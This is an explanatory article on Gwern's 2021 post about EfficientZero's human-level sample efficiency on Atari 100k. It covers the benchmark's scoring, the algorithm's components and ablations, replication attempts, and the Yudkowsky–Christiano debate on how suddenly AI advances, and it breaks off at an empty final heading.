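# Gwern's 2021 post on EfficientZero and the sample efficiency of reinforcement learning

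## What did Gwern post, and what did he claim?

EfficientZero is a computer program that learns Atari video games by trial and error. In 2021 its developers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reported that after about two hours of play on each of 26 games, the program had a higher average score than the person whose scores the field uses as its human reference. On 2 November 2021 Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, posted a link to their paper on LessWrong, a discussion forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum.

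Gwern's post, *EfficientZero* (2021), reproduces the abstract of *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and adds two sentences. Gwern wrote that some people had treated poor sample efficiency on the ALE, a standard set of Atari games, as "a reason to downplay DRL progress or implications" (DRL is deep reinforcement learning). He also wrote that the main gain in EfficientZero, the one "pushing it past the human benchmark", came from "some simple self-supervised learning". He made his other points in the comments. Ruby, a LessWrong moderator, later curated the post, selecting it for the site's wider readership, and called the paper "a notable result for AGI progress" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of things people can).

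### Why the need for data counted against deep reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In an Atari game, the reward is the score. In deep RL, a neural network with many layers takes in the screen and chooses a joystick movement. Sample efficiency is how well the agent performs after a given amount of experience. It is separate from computing power, since a program can do a lot of computation on very little experience.

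The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is software that lets programs play more than 60 Atari 2600 games, from Pong to mazes that take hundreds of correct moves to get through. It became the usual test for deep RL after DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned 49 of the games in 2015 from only the pixels and the score, and matched or beat a human player on 29. DQN needed 200 million video frames of each game. At 60 frames a second, that is about 925 hours (more than five weeks) of continuous play, compared with about two hours of practice for the human player.

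*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) based an argument on this gap, using the game Frostbite as its test case. The player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. After all its hours of play, DQN reached less than 10% of the human score. Improved versions reached 83% and 96%, but they also learned slowly. The first scored below 3.5% after two hours, 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play. People grasp the basics of the game in minutes. The paper took this as a sign that people and DQN may be learning different kinds of knowledge, by different mechanisms. It proposed that machines would need some of what people bring to a new task, such as an intuitive grasp of physics and of other agents' goals.

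A reviewer of the paper objected that the comparison is unfair, because the human arrives with years of related experience and DQN starts from nothing. The paper agrees and makes this its point, saying that people never start from scratch, "and that is the secret to their success". On a strong reading, this implies that a program with no such background should not be able to learn at human speed. Gwern did not name the people he had in mind, but this is the kind of position that his first sentence describes, and his later argument disputes the part about prior knowledge.

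### What Atari 100k measures

EfficientZero's result comes from Atari 100k, a benchmark that the developers of SimPLe, an earlier program, introduced to test learning from little data. The agent gets 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. Each step is one decision and lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames per game, or an hour and 51 minutes of play. DQN had 500 times as much. Researchers still use the benchmark. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared four agents on the same 26 games in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*.

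Raw scores cannot be averaged across games, because a good result is 20 points in Pong and tens of thousands in Asterix. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1, or 100%. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play earns 1.7 points, the human reference is 30.5, and EfficientZero averaged 414.1. The agent's margin over random play is 412.4 points and the human's is 28.8, so the normalised score is 412.4 / 28.8 = 14.32, or 1,432%. The table gives results for some other games from the revised version of the paper by Ye and colleagues.

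| Game | Random play | Human reference | EfficientZero | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 414.1 | 1,432% |
| Krull | 1,598.0 | 2,665.5 | 5,663.3 | 381% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.1 | 116% |
| Frostbite | 65.2 | 4,334.7 | 296.3 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 96.7 | 0.1% |

The scores vary so widely that the choice of average matters a lot. The abstract that Gwern quoted gives a mean of 190.4% and a median of 116.0%; the revision has 194.3% and 109.0%. A few very high scores pull up the mean of the 26 normalised scores. Without Breakout, it drops from 194% to about 145%. The revised median is halfway between Q*bert's 102% and Pong's 116%, and would not change if Breakout's score doubled. EfficientZero beat the human reference in 14 of the 26 games.

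Many later papers prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) adopts it because Breakout, Boxing and Krull are easy for RL agents and would otherwise inflate the mean. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports it alongside the mean and median for agents trained on the full 200 million frames. Researchers normally compute it over individual training runs, but a rough version using EfficientZero's averages for the 26 games, without the top six and bottom six, is about 105%. That still supports the claim of human-level performance, but not "nearly twice human". DQN, with 500 times the data, had a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on the same games.

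The human score in these comparisons comes from one person. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a summary of the DQN work, describes the 100% mark as the score of a professional games tester. The tester had about two hours of practice on each game and, according to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, had probably encountered some of the games before. The Frostbite figure is an average over 30 sessions of at most five minutes each.

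The human baseline is not a high bar for skill. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) calls it a beginner's baseline and reports that, on the same scale, the median world record across 58 Atari games is about 4,400%. But a person with two hours of practice is a sensible comparison for a program with two hours of practice when the question is how fast each learns. The world records aren't relevant to that question because they took players far longer.

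People can learn faster than the tester did. Two of the researchers behind the Frostbite argument watched two minutes of expert play on video before trying the game themselves. Within 20 minutes of practice, they had scored 7,810 and 6,710 in single sessions, compared with the tester's average of 4,335. This was an informal trial with only two players, and unlike EfficientZero, they had a demonstration to copy.

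*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, a paper on a later Atari-playing agent, points out that the reference values also vary. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists two sets, which differ in how each game begins. The human score for Ms. Pac-Man is 6,951.6 in one set and 15,375.0 in the other, and EfficientZero's table uses the lower value.

### Gwern's argument in the comments

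Gwern made his main argument in reply to an anonymous commenter, who had called the phrase "500 times less data" clickbait because it compared EfficientZero with DQN rather than with the best recent systems. Gwern said that the figure only gave an idea of how far the field had come since DQN, and that DQN itself did much better with little data when researchers tuned it for that. He was interested instead in the fact that EfficientZero had "hit human-level sample-efficiency", and in the conditions under which it had done so.

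One condition was the amount of computation, which Gwern put at something "like a GPU-day", meaning one graphics processor, the chip researchers usually use to train neural networks, running for a day. That figure is right to within an order of magnitude. Another commenter, Razied, reported from the paper that 100,000 training steps took seven hours on four GPUs, or 28 GPU-hours, and that a full run had 220,000 steps. At that rate, training on one game takes about two and a half GPU-days. Each game needs its own run because EfficientZero trains a separate network for each one.

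The other condition was that EfficientZero had no outside knowledge. It used no transfer learning, so it carried nothing over from one game to the next. It had no "extremely good priors learned from a lifetime of playing other games and tasks", and it had not trained on any large store of recorded play. It did use self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from the data itself rather than the score, but only on its own two hours of experience. Gwern ended the list with "Hence, concerning."

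Gwern did not explain how he got from the list to the verdict, but the reasoning is easy to infer. Defenders of deep RL had long attributed people's faster learning to their prior knowledge. If a program without that knowledge can match a person who has it, then deep RL is not inherently slow to learn, and adding prior knowledge could make it faster still. For readers who worry about how soon powerful AI will arrive, that removes one of the more reassuring reasons to expect it to take a long time.

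This argument is sound for averages but weaker for Frostbite, the game the critics chose to show the need for prior knowledge and planning. After two hours of play, EfficientZero scored 296 points on it, about 5% of the way from random play to the tester's score. SPR, the best earlier program on the benchmark, had scored 1,821. EfficientZero's results refuted the general claim that deep RL needs hundreds of hours where people need two, but they left mostly intact the narrower claim that some games require knowledge the program has no time to acquire.

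The second sentence of the post has firmer support. When Ye and colleagues removed only the self-supervised component, the mean score fell from 194% of the human level to 88%. The component adapts SimSiam, an existing method for learning from images, and trains the program to make its prediction of the next moment of the game match what then happens. Gwern's word "simple" matters as much as the size of the effect, because such a large gain from a simple idea suggests that there may be others like it to find.

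In a bracketed aside in the same comment, Gwern wrote that he was wondering, not for the first time, what the human brain does with the "5-10 additional orders of magnitude more compute" that some people think human-level intelligence must require. That is a factor of 100,000 to 10 billion. He was suggesting that such estimates may be much too high, since a GPU-day was enough to match a person's rate of learning. This is the least rigorous of his points, because a brain learning Breakout is also seeing, moving a hand and maintaining everything else it knows, and an Atari score measures very little of that.

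Gwern attached no date, probability or bet to any of this. The closest he came to a forecast was a remark that Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two games outside the benchmark in which reward comes only after a long run of correct actions, should not be "incredibly hard to solve". His remarks do have consequences that one can check, though they are inferences from what he wrote and not predictions that he made. If he was right:

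- Other groups should have reached the human mark on Atari 100k as well, by the median and the interquartile mean and not just the mean, and without enormous computing budgets.
- More simple additions should have kept raising the scores, and the same ideas should have worked on tasks other than Atari.
- Agents that do bring knowledge from other games, or from large stores of recorded play, should have needed far less than two hours to learn a new game.
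- Agents that plan with a learned model should have solved the games that depend on exploration.
- Critics should have stopped citing Atari as evidence that deep RL needs too much data, or moved the objection to harder tasks.

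## How did EfficientZero learn Atari games from two hours of play?

EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019. MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, mastered Go and chess by playing against itself, but its programmers had to supply the rules so that it could look ahead. MuZero learns its own model of what each action leads to, so it can also plan in Atari games without being given the rules. Ye and colleagues started from MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that learns more from each hour of play by revisiting stored games, and made three changes to it.

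### MuZero Reanalyze

MuZero does not predict the pixels of the next screen. A model that did so would spend most of its capacity on details that make no difference to the choice of action, as the LessWrong writer 1a3orn points out in *EfficientZero: How It Works* (2021). Instead, MuZero compresses the screen into an internal state, which is a block of numbers, and makes its predictions from that. It uses five functions, all of them neural networks:

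- **Representation**, $s_t = H(o_t)$, turns the observation $o_t$ (the four most recent screens) into an internal state.
- **Dynamics**, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = G(s_t, a_t)$, predicts the next internal state if the agent takes action $a_t$.
- **Reward**, $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$, predicts the points that the action earns.
- **Value**, $v_t = V(s_t)$, estimates all future reward from that state, with later rewards counting slightly less.
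- **Policy**, $p_t = P(s_t)$, gives each action a probability, as a first guess at what to do.

Before each move, the program improves on that first guess with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The root of the tree is the current state and the branches are possible actions. Each simulation follows the branches down from the root until it reaches an action that the search has not yet tried there. The dynamics function then predicts the resulting state, the value function rates it, and the program uses the rating to update the average value $Q$ of every action on the path. At each branch, the search takes the action with the highest

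$$Q(s,a) + 1.25\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $N$ counts how often the search has tried an action. The $Q$ term favours actions that have turned out well so far. The rest favours actions that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. (The published formula adds a logarithmic term to the 1.25, but with EfficientZero's 50 simulations per move it comes to less than 0.003.) The share of visits that each action received at the root, $\pi_t$, is usually a better guide than $p_t$ because it takes the predicted consequences into account. The agent chooses its move from $\pi_t$.

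The program stores the screens, actions and rewards in a replay buffer. Training draws samples from the buffer and adjusts all five networks together to reduce a loss with three parts:

$$\text{loss} = \ell(r_t \,|\, u_t) + \lambda_1\, \ell(p_t \,|\, \pi_t) + \lambda_2\, \ell(v_t \,|\, z_t)$$

Each $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from its target, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The three terms compare the predicted reward with the actual reward $u_t$, the policy with the result of the search, and the value with a target $z_t$. The target adds up the next $k$ actual rewards (five, in EfficientZero's settings) and uses the value network's own estimate for everything after that:

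$$z_t = u_t + \gamma u_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} u_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k v_{t+k}$$

The discount $\gamma$ is about 0.988 per step. "Reanalyze" means repeating the search on old positions with the latest networks, so even poor play from the first few minutes yields up-to-date targets.

This was not enough with only two hours of play. In tests by Ye and colleagues, MuZero Reanalyze had a mean score of 56.2% of the human level and a median of 22.7%. The best earlier program, SPR (self-predictive representations), had a mean of 70.4% and a median of 41.5% without any search.

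### The consistency loss

MuZero's loss does not compare the predicted next state with the state that actually follows. The dynamics function learns only indirectly, through reward, value and policy, which are all weak training signals when data are scarce. The reward is a single number and in many games is zero most of the time. The value target depends on the value network's own estimates, which start out random. The policy target comes from a search that relies on the same inaccurate model. These signals add up over hundreds of millions of frames, but much less over 400,000.

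A much richer signal was already available. After each action the agent sees the next screen, and the representation function turns it into a state, which the program can compare with the prediction. EfficientZero's consistency loss does this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{similarity}} = -\cos\big(\text{sg}(P_1(s_{t+1})),\; P_2(P_1(\hat{s}_{t+1}))\big)$$

$P_1$ and $P_2$ are small extra networks, and the cosine is 1 when their outputs point in the same direction. "sg" (stop-gradient) means this loss moves the prediction towards the observed state, not the other way round. An internal state consists of 2,304 numbers (64 grids of 6 by 6), so every step of play now provides thousands of numbers to match, even if the agent scores nothing. The program applies the loss to predictions up to five steps ahead.

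The loss is modeled on SimSiam, which trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image. EfficientZero instead compares the predicted next state with the actual one. The networks could satisfy this loss by giving every screen the same state, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. An anonymous commenter under Gwern's post asked what prevents this. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, answered that the reward and value losses do, because the networks can't predict different rewards from identical states.

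The idea of predicting one's own future states also predates EfficientZero. SPR used a very similar loss, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. But SPR is model-free, so it uses the predictions only to improve its representation of the screen, and learns the value of each action directly. EfficientZero also uses its predictions to plan. 1a3orn summarizes EfficientZero as "MuZero plus SPR", which covers the largest change but omits two others.

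Ye and colleagues checked what the consistency loss does by training a separate network to redraw the game screen from the agent's internal states. The network could redraw the screen from the current state whether or not the agent had trained with the loss, but it could do so from predicted future states only if the agent had. They also tested whether the benefit came from the small random shifts and brightness changes they apply to the images. In eight games, agents without those alterations did about as well overall as the full version, while agents without the loss did far worse. In Q\*bert, for example, the full version scored 15,269, compared with 14,286 without the alterations and 2,305 without the loss.

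It is less clear why the loss helps so much. 1a3orn found the result puzzling because the loss does not distinguish the features of the screen that matter from those that don't. Matching every feature could waste capacity, just as predicting every pixel could. The redrawing test shows that the predicted states become more faithful to the screen, but it doesn't explain why that fidelity is worth the capacity it uses.

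### The value prefix

When the ball in Pong is heading past a paddle that isn't moving, the player will clearly lose a point, but the exact step is hard to predict. MuZero predicts the reward at each step, and small errors in its predicted states build up the further ahead it predicts. Ye and colleagues call this the state aliasing problem.

The search has no need for the exact step. When it rates an action, it uses the sum of the rewards along a path plus the value of the state at the end:

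$$Q(s_t,a) = \underbrace{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i}}_{\text{value prefix}} + \gamma^k v_{t+k}$$

EfficientZero therefore predicts the sum, called the value prefix, directly from the whole sequence of predicted states. It uses an LSTM, a type of network that carries memory from one step to the next. To test this change alone, Ye and colleagues collected 100,000 steps of Pong from a half-trained agent and trained both kinds of predictor on them. The one that predicted each reward separately had lower error on the training data but much higher error on held-out data, which is a sign of overfitting, or memorising details of the training examples.

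The explanation does not fit all of the results. According to the paper, the value prefix matters most where rewards are rare, as in Pong, and less where they are frequent, as in Q\*bert. Yet removing it lowered the Pong score only from 20.6 to 16.8, while the Q\*bert score fell from 15,458 to 6,360. Scores in Crazy Climber and Boxing rose without it. Hoagy Cunningham, who wrote a version of the program from scratch and described it in *Remaking EfficientZero (as best I can)*, also doubted the explanation and guessed that the sum is simply less noisy to learn from.

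### The off-policy correction

The value target $z_t$ includes rewards that the agent collected in the past. If the agent played worse then, those rewards understate what it would earn from the same position now. Reanalyze can update the estimate at the end of the sum, but it can't change what the agent did. RL researchers call such data off-policy because a different policy produced it. The problem is worse for a program with little data, because it has to reuse old play heavily.

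EfficientZero uses fewer of the actual rewards when the data are older, and runs a new search from the point where they stop:

$$z_t = u_t + \gamma u_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} u_{t+l-1} + \gamma^l\, \bar{v}_{t+l}$$

Here $\bar{v}_{t+l}$ is the average value that the new search finds, and $l$ starts at five. In the revised paper's settings, $l$ drops by one for every 30,000 training steps since the agent played that part of the game, to a minimum of one. In Up N Down, a driving game, the correction reduced the average error of the value targets from 0.657 to 0.569. The shorter horizon seems to account for most of the correction's benefit. In Q\*bert, the score fell from 15,269 to 7,945 when Ye and colleagues kept the horizon fixed, but only to 14,738 when they left out the new search.

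### What the scores rest on

To find out how much each change contributed, Ye and colleagues retrained the agent with one removed at a time. The table gives the averages from the first version of the paper, which Gwern linked to. The last column is a count from the individual game scores.

| Agent | Mean | Median | Games above human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 190.4% | 116.0% | 14 |
| Without consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% | 4 |
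| Without value prefix | 148.2% | 55.2% | 10 |
| Without off-policy correction | 147.5% | 83.6% | 12 |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 56.2% | 22.7% | 5 |
| SPR | 70.4% | 41.5% | 7 |

Gwern cited these removal tests when he wrote that the self-supervised part, the consistency loss, was the main gain and pushed the program past the human benchmark. He was right about the mean score: the other two changes together raise MuZero Reanalyze from 56% to 88% of the human level, and adding the consistency loss raises it to 190%. The consistency loss is also the only part whose removal brings the mean below 100%. His claim is only half right for the median, because the consistency loss still contributes the most, but removing any of the three changes leaves the median below the human level.

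The median is fragile, though, because there is a wide gap in the scores around the human reference. Twelve games were below the reference, the highest being Freeway at 74%, and 14 were above it, the lowest being Q\*bert at 115%. With 26 games, the median is halfway between the 13th and 14th scores, at the edge of this gap. If any one of the 14 had dropped below Freeway's level, the median would have fallen to about 94%. The finding that all three parts are needed for the median result therefore depends on a handful of games.

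The mean has the opposite weakness, because a few high scores can dominate it. In the first version, Breakout (about 14 times the human level) and the shooting game Demon Attack (about 7 times) contribute 43% of the sum used to calculate the mean. The mean of the other 24 games is 118%, and it falls to 93% without the next two highest, Krull and Boxing. Private Eye contributes almost nothing, and 11 games are below half the human level. EfficientZero was far better than the human reference at some games and far worse at others, with few in between.

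### What changed in the revision

The first version gives scores over 32 evaluation seeds, meaning the trained agent played 32 test games from different random starts. It does not give how many times Ye and colleagues trained an agent for each game. This matters because two training runs with identical settings can produce very different players. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) warned that results on Atari 100k vary especially widely and often need many more runs than the usual handful.

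The revision averages three training runs per game, each with 32 test games. It also shortens training from 220,000 to 120,000 network updates and changes a few other settings. The mean rose to 194.3% and the median fell to 109.0%. The revised paper by Ye and colleagues gives the new averages in a table but still has the old ones in its text.

The averages barely moved, but the individual runs in Ye and colleagues' appendix differ a lot. The three Asterix runs scored 18,422, 43,220 and 15,031. In Up N Down, two runs scored over 20,000 and one scored 8,096, below the human reference of 11,693. The median across games is 116% for the first runs, 91% for the second and 109% for the third. This grouping is arbitrary, since the agent trains on each game separately, but it shows that a single set of runs could easily have missed the human level. For Q\*bert, the main table lists 13,782, but the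 three runs in the appendix average 14,449. With the higher figure, the median would be 111.5%.

Ye and colleagues do not seem to have repeated the removal tests, since the revised table compares the new three-run scores with the same figures as before for the reduced agents. The effect of the consistency loss is large enough to remain clear despite this mismatch. The other two parts differ by less than one percentage point in the mean, which is too little to rank them.

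### Robot control and computing costs

Ye and colleagues also tried the program on three simulated control tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000, again using 100,000 steps of experience. Because the search needs a fixed list of actions, they divided each continuous control into five settings, which limited them to simple tasks. The later EfficientZero V2 removed that restriction. The comparison includes CURL, the previous best program that learned from images, and SAC, a standard algorithm that here received the true positions and speeds of the objects.

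| Task | CURL (images) | SAC (true state) | MuZero | EfficientZero (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pole upright | 582 | 835 | 219 | 813 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 538 | 746 | 493 | 952 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 769 | 746 | 542 | 942 |

These averages come from ten seeds, and EfficientZero's scores varied less than CURL's. The results are decent evidence that the method isn't specific to Atari, though success on three easy tasks doesn't show that it would work on a robot.

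EfficientZero takes seven hours on four GPUs for 100,000 training steps, according to the paper. At that rate, the revision's 120,000 steps take about 34 GPU-hours per game, or 1.4 GPU-days. This is closer to Gwern's "GPU-day" than the two and a half GPU-days implied by the first version's settings. MuZero used 64 of Google's TPU chips for 12 hours per game, according to the same paper. EfficientZero needs less computation partly because its network is smaller, with one block of layers in the dynamics function where MuZero had 16.

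### Attempts to reproduce the result

Cunningham's version learned to balance a pole on a cart but struggled with Atari. He had only a laptop and Google's Colab service to train it on, and could not tell whether the code had a mistake or the model just needed more training. When a reader asked whether anyone had replicated the original scores, he searched and found nobody who had.

Gigglebit Studios made a better-equipped attempt, *EfficientZero Remastered*, using computing power provided by the AI company Stability AI. Its agents scored well, and far outperformed the human reference in Breakout, but fell short of the published results. Gigglebit suggested that the cause might be different hardware and software, or that research papers tend to showcase their best results. Progress tended to stall between 75,000 and 100,000 steps. The released models usually come from a single seed, so some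 of the shortfall could be chance.

Each model cost about $50 to train. Gigglebit reported one to two days of training on a single A100, a high-end GPU, compared with the paper's seven hours. Counting the paper's four GPUs and 120,000 steps removes most of the difference, because its total comes to 34 GPU-hours, which is also between one and two days. The project therefore supports the claim that EfficientZero learns quickly at modest cost, but it does not support the exact scores.

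## How large was the advance, and what did people conclude from it in 2021?

The anonymous commenter who called "500 times less data" clickbait rejected DQN as the comparison because learning curves usually rise steeply and then flatten out. After 200 million frames DQN is on the flat part, and a better algorithm passes DQN's final score while its own curve is still steep. By that measure, almost any newer program will look tens or hundreds of times more efficient.

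Gwern agreed, and added that researchers usually tune Atari agents to save computing time, because simulating frames takes almost no computation. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, becomes about ten times as sample-efficient if it trains more often on the play it has stored. Tuned this way, it averages 26% of the human level on Atari 100k. EfficientZero's 190% is still far higher, but the gap is much smaller than one would expect from a factor of 500.

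### How much data would the older method have needed?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, asked Gwern how many frames the data-saving version of MuZero would need to match EfficientZero. That number is more informative than the ratio of their scores, because doubling a score might take twice as much play or a hundred times as much.

Nobody had run that experiment, so Gwern made a guess from the chart at the front of the paper. It shows MuZero Reanalyze at about 50% of the human level and EfficientZero at about 190%. He assumed that both programs were still on the part of the curve where the score grows roughly in proportion to experience:

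$$\frac{190}{50} = 3.8, \qquad 3.8 \times 200{,}000 = 760{,}000 \text{ frames}$$

The benchmark allows 400,000 frames, so the answer should have been about 1.5 million. The mistake doesn't affect the ratio, but using the exact averages changes it slightly. EfficientZero's score is 3.4 times MuZero Reanalyze's by the mean (190.4 / 56.2) and 5.1 times by the median (116.0 / 22.7).

The straight line is a bigger problem, and it probably makes the estimate too low. Gwern himself cited a mean of 2,100% for MuZero Reanalyze after 200 million frames. If the score had kept growing in proportion from 56% at 400,000 frames, it would have been about 28,000%. Suppose instead that the score grows as $n^p$, where $n$ is the number of frames. The two known points then give

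$$p = \frac{\ln(2100/56.2)}{\ln 500} \approx 0.58, \qquad 3.4^{1/0.58} \approx 8$$

so MuZero Reanalyze would need about eight times the data, not four. I wouldn't be the first to distrust a curve drawn through two points, and these two are not even strictly comparable, because the higher score covers 57 games and comes from DeepMind's own, larger program.

That makes eight a rough figure, but it shows how much the fourfold estimate depends on the straight line. Gwern wanted someone to train both programs on several amounts of data to see whether EfficientZero's lead grows with experience or stays constant.

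EfficientZero's mean score is only 2.7 times that of SPR, the previous record holder, and its median score is 2.8 times SPR's. Assuming scores rise in proportion to the amount of data, EfficientZero also cut the data needed by those factors.

### Did the jump refute the view that AI advances gradually?

Yudkowsky wanted the number because he was debating Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, about how suddenly AI will advance. Christiano expects that where many people work on something valuable, most progress comes in small steps. Yudkowsky thinks one project can pull far ahead with a few new ideas. In a written exchange on 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky told Christiano that EfficientZero, if the result was real, seemed to be "straight-up falsifying" the gradual view for present-day AI. He considered MuZero's line of research the closest thing to a path to AGI, and DeepMind had put substantial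 effort into it.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, replied that a score 2.7 or 2.8 times the previous record was a big deal but did not seem crazy. Yudkowsky answered that score ratios mean little and that the question was how much more data the older method would need. Christiano agreed that frames were the right unit for measuring the advance. Yudkowsky then passed on Gwern's estimate that the older method would need about four times as much data.

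Christiano thought the true figure was probably higher, but he did not find a fourfold gain surprising. He roughly guessed that MuZero had been a twofold improvement on the best method of a year earlier, which had been a fourfold improvement on the one before that. Gains of four, two and four times in successive years suggest a fast-moving field without a sudden break. He also pointed out that few people were competing. DeepMind had not designed MuZero for such small amounts of data, and the previous record belonged to SPR, which came from a small academic group.

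Christiano also argued that the ingredients already existed in SPR's self-prediction and MuZero's search. He said that combining the two would have comfortably beaten the record even if neither helped the other. In the published scores, taking the better of SPR and MuZero Reanalyze in each game gives a mean of 91% of the human level and a median of 48%, compared with 70% and 42% for SPR alone. That beats the record but closes less than a fifth of the gap between SPR and EfficientZero. Most of the gain came from the parts working together and from the two smaller changes. Christiano guessed that academics would have predicted a large gain from the combination but were put off by the difficulty of reimplementing MuZero.

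Richard Ngo, another participant, suggested that Yudkowsky could reply that DeepMind believed sample efficiency and Atari were on the path to AGI, so if it had neglected this problem, that would count against the idea that effort goes where it matters. Christiano doubted that DeepMind cared much about learning Atari in two hours, which he saw as mostly learning to perceive the screen from very few images. He said EfficientZero's result would have surprised him more if DeepMind had already made a comparable effort and failed. In that case he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of big progress.

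Christiano's defence succeeds because his claim is about crowded, valuable fields, and a jump on a little-studied benchmark doesn't contradict it. But as Yudkowsky noted, smooth progress on unprofitable benchmarks then can't be strong evidence for the gradual view either. Christiano also accepted that his view depends on transformative AI coming from mainstream research. If the decisive work happens in a neglected field, his argument doesn't rule out a large jump there. He conceded that the result favoured anyone whose expectations were a little more spread out than his own, though the shift is modest. If one person gave such a jump a 20% chance and another 10%, seeing it happen would only double the odds in favour of the first.

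### Was the result above the trend?

Flo Dorner, who had measured the trend, commented on LessWrong that the improvement was not extremely far off that trend but was "definitely a bit more than I would have expected this year". He added that Atari 100k uses a subset of easier games.

In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) fixed a score and compared how many frames different algorithms needed to reach it, defining sample efficiency as the inverse of that number. He took the numbers from learning curves in published papers, noted the best result so far at each publication date, and fitted an exponential curve to those records. The number of frames needed to match DQN's median score on 57 Atari games halved about every 11 months. With three stronger algorithms as the standard, estimates of the halving time ranged from 10 to 18 months. Progress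 was faster in simulated control tasks where the agent sees only images, with sample efficiency doubling roughly every four to nine months.

At the Atari rates, efficiency should rise by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 in a year, so a fourfold gain in one year is well above the trend. But SPR came out in July 2020, about 16 months before EfficientZero, and over that period the same rates give a factor of 1.9 to 3.0. The factor of 2.7 or 2.8 from the comparison with SPR is near the top of this range, which fits Dorner's verdict. The comparison with his trend is rough because the trend covers more games and much larger amounts of data.

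Gwern criticised the plot that Dorner posted with his comment for mixing agents tuned to save data with agents that were not, such as the two versions of Rainbow. The apparent trend therefore depended partly on which version was published first. The plot also seemed to leave out several programs built for Atari 100k. Dorner replied that he had omitted some results because researchers had switched between sets of games, and that the plot showed only each year's best. Another reader noticed that the plot did include SPR, under an earlier name. Dorner agreed that changing goals distort the trend.

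Dorner noted that two of the most striking 2019 results with little data came from running Rainbow, a 2017 algorithm, with new settings. He took them as a sign of renewed attention more than of new ideas. This supports Christiano's point that gains come easily when people first start working on a problem. Dorner also warned against extending the curves too far. If the trend on one simulated walking task continued, an agent would learn the task from a single frame within six and a half years.

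### A parallel result from DeepMind

Beth Barnes, who also took part in the exchange with Christiano, found the consistency loss so obvious that she wondered why DeepMind had not tried it. DeepMind had been trying something very similar on other games. Within days of the EfficientZero paper, *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) reported the results of adding self-supervised losses to MuZero Reanalyze. Ankesh Anand had also worked on SPR.

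The agents trained for 30 million frames on 500 levels of each game in Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games with automatically generated levels. They then played levels they had never seen. The maximum score is 1.

| Agent | Mean score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Model-free version of MuZero | 0.36 |
| The same, with a learned model but no planning | 0.45 |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 0.50 |
| MuZero with image reconstruction | 0.57 |
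| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with SPR's loss | 0.64 |

The contrastive loss trains the agent to identify which later frame could follow the current one. With it, MuZero reached its usual final score in a third of the frames. From the early part of the learning curves, Gwern estimated a fivefold gain over plain MuZero, which he called "reasonably parallel" to EfficientZero. The result makes it less likely that EfficientZero's gain was a quirk of 26 Atari games or of one team's code.

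Self-supervision helped agents play new levels of a familiar game, but Anand and colleagues found that it barely helped when the agents had only ten training levels. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it brought no clear benefit when the agent faced a new task with a different reward. A better model of the world didn't help the agent work out what the new task required. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded on 26.5% of attempts at new ones, and on 25.0% with image reconstruction added.

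Gwern put the self-supervised agent at more than 200 times the sample efficiency of PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of PPO, objected that with 500 levels the main difficulty is overfitting to those levels, so the number of frames is not very informative. Anand replied that the team had also trained on unlimited levels and that the advantage remained. Schulman pointed out that those results did not include a PPO curve. Anand then compared them with published results for PPO and its successor PPG, reading the scores off a chart: about 0.25 for PPO, 0.52 for PPG, 0.68 for MuZero and 0.93 for MuZero with reconstruction.

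Schulman was also puzzled that even the model-free version did so well, since entrants had won a recent Procgen contest with modified versions of PPO and PPG. Anand explained that his version used a much larger network than usual and trained on each piece of stored experience about 20 times, and he guessed that these two differences mattered most. Schulman found this convincing. The explanation implies that part of the gap between MuZero and older methods came from using more computation on each frame, as with the retuned Rainbow.

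### The "Atari fifty" milestone

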